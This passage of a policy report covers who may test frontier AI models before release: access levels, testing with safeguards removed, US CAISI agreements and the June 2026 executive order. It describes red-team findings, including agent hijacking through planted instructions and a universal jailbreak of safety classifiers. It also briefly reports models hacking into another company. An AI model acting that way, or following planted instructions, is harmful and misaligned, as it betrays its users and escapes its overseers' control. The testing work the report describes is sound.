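# Who may test a frontier AI model: national rules, company terms and agreements between governments

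## What evaluators need from a model, and who can grant it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company that builds one normally tests it before release to learn whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it behaves unsafely when left to work alone. An outside evaluation is the same kind of testing done by people who do not work for the developer. Some work for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Others work for independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. An outside evaluation done before a model's release is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

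The case for outside evaluation resembles the case for outside accountants. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that the public has good reason to doubt companies that assess their own work. They add that publishing more documents would not solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Yet most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Many of the strongest models run only on computers that the developer controls, so what evaluators can do depends on the access they are given.

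That matters because it is fairly easy to show that a model can do something, but very hard to show that it can't. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because of a refusal, a filter, a clumsy prompt or too little time. Evaluators call a missed dangerous ability a false negative. Limited access can also lead testers to overstate a danger because they couldn't repeat a run or see how the developer got its own figures.

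### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time. Signatories of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice undertake to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code leaves that word largely undefined. The paper proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to clarify it.

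With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access also covers the model's internal workings. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Activations are the intermediate numbers in this computation. Gradients measure how the output would change if the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, changed slightly. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It includes some of these quantities, as well as fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data.

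| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model before release, snapshots from its training, a "helpful-only" variant without training to refuse, and filters that testers can switch off | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Adds fine-tuning towards a goal that the evaluator defines mathematically |
| Information | Topics in and left out of the training data, system prompt, tools, the developer's assertions about its own tests, design and performance of safeguards | Adds run-time settings, non-public tool configurations and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Adds the make-up of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and staff access rules |
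| Internals | None, though the chain of thought is visible | Token probabilities, control over sampling, responses of the filters | Activations, gradients, logits and the filters themselves |
| Working days | At least 20 | At least 20 | More than 20 |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in capability | A step change, where the release decision hangs on the result |

AL1, the lowest level, includes a model without its refusals and a description of how the filters work, neither of which a paying customer gets. Charnock and colleagues label this level "minimal information", which understates it. They match AL1 to what the EU code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to methods more innovative than that.

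By this scale, access in January 2026 was uneven. AISI and Apollo Research had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the US company Anthropic, which was too short for AL1. AISI and CAISI had gone further in testing safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic had given them several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outsiders doing white-box testing on a closed model. They consider AL2 clearly within reach for the companies, which seems fair because developers had already offered most of its tools separately. But they worked from public reports, and private arrangements may have given testers more access.

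One kind of access can partly make up for a lack of another. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905). An evaluator who can read token probabilities can compute the chance of that exact answer directly, and so needs far fewer runs and days. This substitution has limits, since a backdoor (hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off) is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the whole training dataset.

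### Testing with the safeguards off

The version of the model is the most important item in the table. In an invented example, an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks that each involve breaking into a practice computer. With the public safeguards on, the model refuses or a filter blocks it in 93 cases, and it completes 3 of the remaining 7, for a score of 3%. The evaluator then gets a reduced-safeguard model, a version with refusals and filters weakened or removed to show its full capability. This version attempts all 100 tasks and completes 68.

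Chance does not explain the gap, because with 100 tasks the margin of error on the second score is only about nine points either way. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is what an ordinary user can get on the day of the test without trying to evade the filters. The second is closer to what a criminal could get after finding a way around the filters, or a foreign intelligence service after stealing the weights. If the developer's policy required stricter security above 50%, an evaluator with access only to the public version would not learn that the model had passed that threshold.

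Some safeguards make the public score even harder to interpret by passing blocked requests to a weaker model. If that model completes 20 of the 93 blocked requests, the public score rises to 23%, and the weaker model accounts for most of it.

Anthropic uses this arrangement in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When its classifiers (separate AI systems that watch for misuse) flag a request about cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic turned this substitution off for its own cyber evaluations, so flagged requests failed, and Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. Those runs included no attempts to get past the safeguards. In separate tests, participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards whatever the request, while AISI made progress towards one in a brief first session.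 A score of zero with safeguards on is therefore good evidence about the safeguards, but almost no evidence of what the model can do without them.

### What developers fear from access

Developers have good reason to hesitate before giving evaluators deep access. Their most serious worry is that someone will steal the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer and remove its protections. Evaluators rarely need a copy, since they can run most tests through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work on the company's premises. But deep access still reveals some information about the model, even without a copy. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from token probabilities alone, and activations and gradients make this easier.

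A model with reduced safeguards is also dangerous in itself. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack. Any model under test must also stay inside the test environment. TechSpot, covering Anthropic's September 2026 release, reported that the company had paused outside cyber evaluations and restarted them only after adding containment and monitoring.

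Findings can cause harm if they leak, because a good report on a filter explains how to bypass it, and transcripts of biology tests may name pathogens. Companies can redact such passages or share the full version only with evaluators that have strong security.

Insiders are another risk, since people with legitimate access may abuse it or be careless. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other industries manage this risk by screening staff, setting accounts to expire, logging every action, and limiting each person's access to what the job requires. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for staff who move between AI companies and their auditors. Charnock and colleagues judge the risks manageable with tools of this kind, and their argument is persuasive for AL1 and AL2. White-box work on closed models has less of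 a track record. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, has mapped the trade-off between access and risk in an Access-Risk Matrix.

### Four sources of permission

Most outside testing depends on the company's consent, which the developer and evaluator set out in a contract. CAISI's agreements with AI companies are also voluntary. A company can consent to very extensive access, but it sets the terms. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees these contracts and that developers have considerable influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

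A legal duty removes the company's choice. The main example is the EU AI Act, which gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, powers that do not depend on the developer's goodwill. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, but they take on its requirements once they do.

An export licence works differently, because it gives an evaluator nothing by itself. Where a government controls the export of a model, a developer willing to show it to a foreign tester may still need permission. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a tester's nationality can matter as much as their employer. Such controls affected Anthropic's customers in 2026. The company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page has notices about an earlier model, Mythos 5, first that it was unavailable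 and later that a set of US organisations had regained access with the government's approval.

Anyone may download an open-weight model without asking the developer, switch off its refusals and inspect its activations for as long as they like. Much of the evidence for white-box methods comes from such models. But unless the developer gave testers earlier access, they can start only when the weights are released to everyone, and no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The weights also do not come with the training data or the developer's internal test reports.

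### The Mythos and Fable models

Several of the disputes of 2026 concern one family of models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). This general-purpose model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally. It gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing critical software before attackers acquire similar tools. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations joined them.

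On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). These were overwhelmingly operators of infrastructure and maintainers of widely used code. They received the model to find and fix holes in their own systems, not to judge whether the model is safe. Anthropic named safety testers only among the groups it would prioritise in later rounds.

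A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with the classifiers described above, which also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Axios pointed out that the public version came less than three months after a model too dangerous for general use. Some security specialists disliked the speed. "Constraints at the interface don't change the underlying math," Andrew Rubin, chief executive of the security firm Illumio, told Poireault (2026), in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*. He meant that attackers will go after the capability itself, which is also the best argument for testing with safeguards off.

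Anthropic kept this division in later versions. It released Fable 5.1 to everyone on 1 September and, according to tbreak, at first limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. In October it opened a wider Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

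Anthropic's benchmark results for version 5.2 show the difference between the two names. On a set of scientific research tasks, where safeguards seldom interfere, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. For its main cybersecurity test, it gives only the Mythos figure, 76.3%. But Mythos does not have every safeguard removed. In June, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for security partners and planned a separate programme for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber ones left in place. An evaluator measuring the full range of dangerous abilities may need a version that neither group has.

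### Six questions to ask of any case

News that a government has tested a model usually answers only the first of these.

1. Who got access? A state institute, an independent evaluator and a corporate customer look for different things.
2. On what authority? A company that consents may still need a licence, and a regulator with a legal power may prefer to negotiate.
3. How deep did it go? The version matters most here, above all whether testers could switch the safeguards off.
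4. How early did it come, and for how long? Findings are worth more while the developer can still change or delay the release.
5. Under what security conditions? These include where the model ran, who could reach it and what records remained.
6. Who could stop it? A developer can withdraw its consent halfway through, and a government can close off a model that the developer was happy to share.

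## The US government's testing agreements with AI companies

No US federal law requires an AI company to let the government test a new model before release. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. These agreements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The Commerce Department had created the institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and cannot regulate what AI companies sell.

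The memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. They also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By the end of 2024 the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested a new model from each company.

Only a weapons specialist can judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon is any good, and most of the government's specialists work outside the standards agency. In November 2024 the institute therefore set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories.

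### The renegotiation

The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its mandate. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The testing continued. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name, with support from both parties.

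That is broadly right about the testing, but the centre also acquired a second job. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits its national security evaluations to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The same mandate tells it to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. So the office that looks for dangers in American models also defends their makers against foreign regulators. (The longer name dates from autumn 2026, when the administration began to call AI "super intelligence". The organisation is the same.)

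On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, bringing the total to five. The earlier partners were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025. NIST did not publish the old and new texts side by side, so outsiders can't tell how the terms changed for OpenAI and Anthropic.

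### What the companies agreed to

A five-paragraph summary of the 2026 agreements is public. The agreements mainly give the government access to models before release and provide for further testing and research afterwards. Testing after release matters because companies keep changing their products and users get around safeguards in ways that testers did not anticipate.

Developers also "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. This access is the most valuable part of the arrangement for measuring dangerous capabilities, but NIST's wording describes a practice and leaves open whether a company must supply such a version when CAISI asks, and who decides which safeguards to remove.

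The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which some tests require. For example, testers checking whether a model gives correct answers about nuclear weapons may have to compare its answers with secret information, and even their questions could reveal something to an adversary. Because of this secrecy, a developer may learn only part of what the testers found in its model. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the secret work probably falls mainly to other agencies. In June 2026 a presidential order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of cyber capability. The order also provides for a separate early-access window of up to 30 days.

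Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. A company that signs with a standards agency may therefore also be showing its unreleased model to defence and intelligence staff. This is sensible if the aim is to find national security risks, because these staff know what a real attack requires, but it also gives more people access to a model whose safeguards are off. NIST's summary includes no limits on how the other agencies may use what they learn.

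Several terms that would determine how well the arrangement works are still private. The summary gives no minimum testing period, whereas Charnock and colleagues ask for 20 working days even at their lowest level of access. It also doesn't specify which new models a company must submit, whether the company must wait for the results before release, who may publish the findings, or how much notice a company must give before leaving.

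Even the summary, the only official description of what the companies had promised, soon disappeared from its original address. On 11 May Rozen, a Reuters reporter, found that the link to the announcement led to an error message. Later it redirected to CAISI's own website. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Removing the page would not have cancelled the agreements, and two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

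### If CAISI objects to a release

None of the published terms lets CAISI block or delay a model. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the agreements' purposes, which means that CAISI reports a problem and the company decides what to do. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. An unpublished clause might require a developer to pause, but nothing in the official summary suggests that one exists.

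The government can still stop a model by other means. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the technical capabilities. According to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which emerged from a struggle among people with access to the president. CAISI had little say over the release even though it had access to the model and belongs to the department that formally made the decision, which made it about as well placed as a testing body could be.

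### What the tests have found

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. If the count starts with the agreements of August 2024, that is about two a month, a respectable pace for a small office. The total is hard to interpret because NIST did not break it down by company or type of test, or say how many evaluations were done before release. An evaluation could be a few days of automated questions or months of work by specialists. The total may also include Chinese open-weight models, which CAISI can test without an agreement.

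Two pieces of work from 2025 are much better documented. That September, NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the testers had done under the 2024 agreements.

The work with OpenAI concerned ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. CAISI staff used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July 2025 and found two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections prevented anyone from exploiting them. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them instead of the user's.

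The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. An attacker could also try again, and if attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts would succeed 75% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

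Conventional security reviewers might well have dismissed the two flaws, as OpenAI's own engineers did. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed them, because they were in the software around it. Finding the attack required people who understood both software security and language models, and early access had given them time to study the design.

CAISI and AISI jointly tested the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping with biological weapons and similar threats. Anthropic gave the two teams several prototype classifier systems, as well as models with different levels of protection, so they could work out which layer had stopped an attack. The teams found ways to mislead the classifiers and to disguise a harmful exchange so that the classifiers did not recognise it. One of these disguises worked as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic decided that patching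 that one technique would not be enough, and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

These accounts come from the parties themselves. The companies had an interest in showing that they fix what testers find, and CAISI depends on the companies for its access. Neither account includes a full list of what the testers tried, so readers can't judge how strong the protections were overall. But both cases ended with a change to the product, which is better evidence that the access was useful than a count of evaluations.

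More recent safety documentation published by OpenAI for GPT-5.6, and by Anthropic for Mythos and Fable, lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. CAISI may have found flaws that neither it nor the companies could disclose, especially if the testing was classified. Transformer also reports that CAISI has about $15 million for the year, including half of a two-year loan, while AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

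### The halt in publication

In June 2026 the public lost most of its remaining access to information about this work. Administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented the new presidential order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal*. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supported a larger role for the NSA, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's experts had earned the trust of the leading companies.

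Khanna, a Democrat, raised the matter again in August, asking Lutnick to justify the blocked reports and the missing documents on the company agreements (*Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, 2026). Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations. In November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

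The halt was only partial. CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the first reports of the pause. Representative Ro Khanna's letter quotes CAISI and AISI's joint evaluation of another Chinese model in July. Both models are open-weight. The publications that Budd's letter gives as useful examples are also about Chinese models. Americans can therefore read more about what their government has found in Chinese models than about what it has found in the unreleased American models that the agreements cover.

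### Whether Meta signed

The agreements of May 2026 did not include Meta, although Tom's Hardware wrote that every major frontier lab in the country now took part. On 23 June the *New York Times* reported that the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models. Stanciuc (2026), summarising the report in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, called the reviews voluntary "at least in name". Meta had not publicly confirmed what the emails contained.

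Meta does not seem to have refused outright. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) reported that it was still in tense negotiations with the Commerce Department. The title of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, is a quotation that apparently came from Meta. On 4 August, Meta joined other companies in Washington to go through a draft of the White House's new framework for testing models, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). That framework is part of the June order, so Meta's attendance does not show that it signed an agreement with CAISI.

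It is unclear whether Meta later signed, and if so when. CAISI has no legal duty to keep a public register of its agreements, and the department had already taken down its announcement about the companies that did sign. A customer or foreign government that wants to know whether CAISI has tested a particular Meta model therefore has to rely on the company or on leaks.

### The case for voluntary agreements, and the case against

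The most obvious advantage of these agreements is speed. CAISI added agreements with three of the world's largest AI developers in one announcement, without waiting for Congress. Over the same period, lawmakers struggled even to put CAISI's existing role into law. In late June 2026 a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write that role into law and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. A procedural rule stopped members from proposing more. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million, but Transformer judged that a dispute over another of its provisions had left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

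Voluntary terms may also make companies more candid. A developer that wants help will show testers its half-finished filters and tell them where it suspects a weakness, as Anthropic did in 2025, while one that fears a penalty has reason to hand over only what the law requires, after its lawyers have checked it. This argument is plausible, and the 2025 work supports it, but the evidence is selective because the public hears about the collaborations that went well and not about the times a company declined to provide a version of a model or provided it too late to be useful.

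NIST also stresses that the drafters left the agreements flexible enough to allow quick responses as AI advances. A fixed legal definition of "frontier model", by contrast, could be out of date within a year. But a flexible agreement can also change for political reasons. CAISI renegotiated the first two agreements to fit a new administration's priorities, and nobody outside the talks knows how much of the original terms survived.

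The main objection is that a company can leave. The agreements carry no published penalty for withdrawal, and a company would be most tempted to withdraw when testing matters most, which is when its model looks dangerous, a rival is about to release and the evaluators want more time. So far the companies seem to have stayed in, but staying constrains them little because the testers can't delay a launch and seldom publish what they find. CAISI has not yet strongly objected to a release that a company wanted to go ahead with.

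The public also has no way to check either side. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards. CAISI publishes very little about the American models it tests and has no power to set binding standards. Officials finalised the newer White House framework in August 2026 but still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy about weaknesses is justified, but that is hardly a reason to withhold a list of signatories, the minimum testing time or the number of models tested before release.

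Reliance on goodwill also leaves the testers vulnerable. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic. Fall took over and resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The director of NIST then became acting head. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

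Critics told ABC News that the closer tie to the White House could lead officials to soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expected it to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the critics' worry is harder to dismiss while the reports stay unpublished, because outsiders couldn't see whether officials had changed a finding.

A stronger CAISI has wide support, including from OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, which has asked policymakers to give it more money and backing. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* that CAISI has earned credibility with industry and government through rigorous work, and that companies' reports on themselves can't replace independent assessment. Writing CAISI into law would protect it from being quietly dissolved,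 but would not by itself require a company to hand over a model. The Great American AI Act would go further by requiring frontier companies to hire a licensed auditor, though as drafted it would let them ignore the auditor's recommendations.

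## The June 2026 executive order and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the US government a second way to see new models early, alongside CAISI's agreements with developers. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't oblige a private company to act without a statute behind it, and under this one participation is voluntary. Yet within four weeks OpenAI was withholding its newest model, GPT-5.6, from the public at the White House's request.

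### What the order provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending computer networks. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

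The agencies must also set a threshold on that test. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered after consulting CISA and several White House and defence officials. Because the test is secret, a developer can't work out alone whether its model is covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins says in a client note, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, that companies whose models have significant cyber skills should expect to have to ask.

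Only cyber skills count towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements for early access.

If a model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also counts the 30 days back from that release, though press reports often count them from the public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected partners on 1 October and to everyone on 15 October, the government's access could start on 1 September, six weeks before the public launch.

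Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply with the order's wording. A full 30-day window contains 20 to 22 weekdays, just enough to meet Charnock and colleagues' minimum of 20. The order doesn't specify whether "access" means an ordinary account or a model with reduced safeguards.

The developer and the government then "collaborate" to select the trusted partners, which get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that agencies should help to obtain such tools. It gives no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure to follow if the developer and the government disagree.

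The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These are the right topics, since they match what developers fear from outside testing, but the order left the details to the framework.

The final clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials keep the powers they hold under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue for breach of the order.

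### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives argued that this would slow their products down, and the signed version cut the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. According to a lobbying firm's analysis, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The analysis calls the signed order a scaled-back version.

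Little else seems to have changed before the order was signed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The shorter window is a loss for evaluators, because 90 days would leave time to test a model, report a flaw and test the repair, whereas 30 days may be enough only for the first round of testing.

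### The request to OpenAI

According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the export control order that took Anthropic's newest models off the market in June. The source said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke on 24 June to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The source also said that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

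The reason, according to the same source, was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and officials wanted to be sure that the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI judged that Sol was below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety policy.

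The government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether it found something that OpenAI missed or was more cautious about the same evidence. The government also had no finished framework to apply, because the deadline for completing one was five weeks away.

The preview began on 26 June. Bloomberg counted 20 partners with access, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI's announcement described them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI only notified the government. But Bloomberg reported that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026).

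In the same announcement, OpenAI said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, partners abroad and the people who defend computer networks. The exclusion of network defenders is the most awkward for the government, since the order's main purpose is to strengthen network defence. Defenders who aren't among the 20 partners cannot use the model during the preview. OpenAI agreed to the request because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks and hoped to help shape a repeatable process.

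CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. On 7 July the source said that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead. Late that night the company announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That was close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had told staff he hoped for.

Officials controlled the timing of GPT-5.6's wider release, which the order doesn't cover. Section 3 provides for government access before the partners receive a model and for a joint choice of partners, but it has no provision on how long a company should then keep the model from everyone else. The division of labour also differed from the order's. Section 3 puts the NSA in charge of judging cyber capability and mentions NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as one of several bodies to consult, yet CAISI did the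 final testing. In June Gizmodo had described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models, and the GPT-5.6 case suggests that officials had not yet settled it.

### The framework that only some companies have seen

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. On 10 September CBS News found that it was still unpublished.

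Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the August meetings or heard about them. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, so the framework may be broader than the order's cyber test.

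It excludes open-weight models and expressly avoids restricting them after release. The exclusion makes some sense after release, when testers need no permission. But before release, an open-weight model is as inaccessible to outside testers as a closed one, and early testing matters more because nobody can recall the model once its weights are public.

During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part, so no single office would be responsible for the review.

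Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release, according to Axios. Testers would then examine the product people will use. But by the time a model is nearly finished, the company has set a launch date and has the least room to make changes. The sources did not mention whether companies must also supply a version with reduced safeguards.

Axios reported in September that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release. Such incidents had already happened by then. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar cases, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Companies had seen a draft of the framework and sent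 back edits, but in September they were essentially relying on their memory of the rules.

The secrecy drew criticism from people who seldom agree about regulation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of large technology companies, told The Morning Dispatch (*The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*) that the public would not know if companies were building harmful capabilities. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for publication in September. Its title refers to the commercial objection that the big companies have read the rules and most of their smaller competitors haven't.

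The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process. That secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them. But officials could publish each side's duties and the rules for choosing partners without revealing the questions.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. The group asked for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus found that they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The government later declined to produce key documents despite a September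 agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Whether companies can refuse

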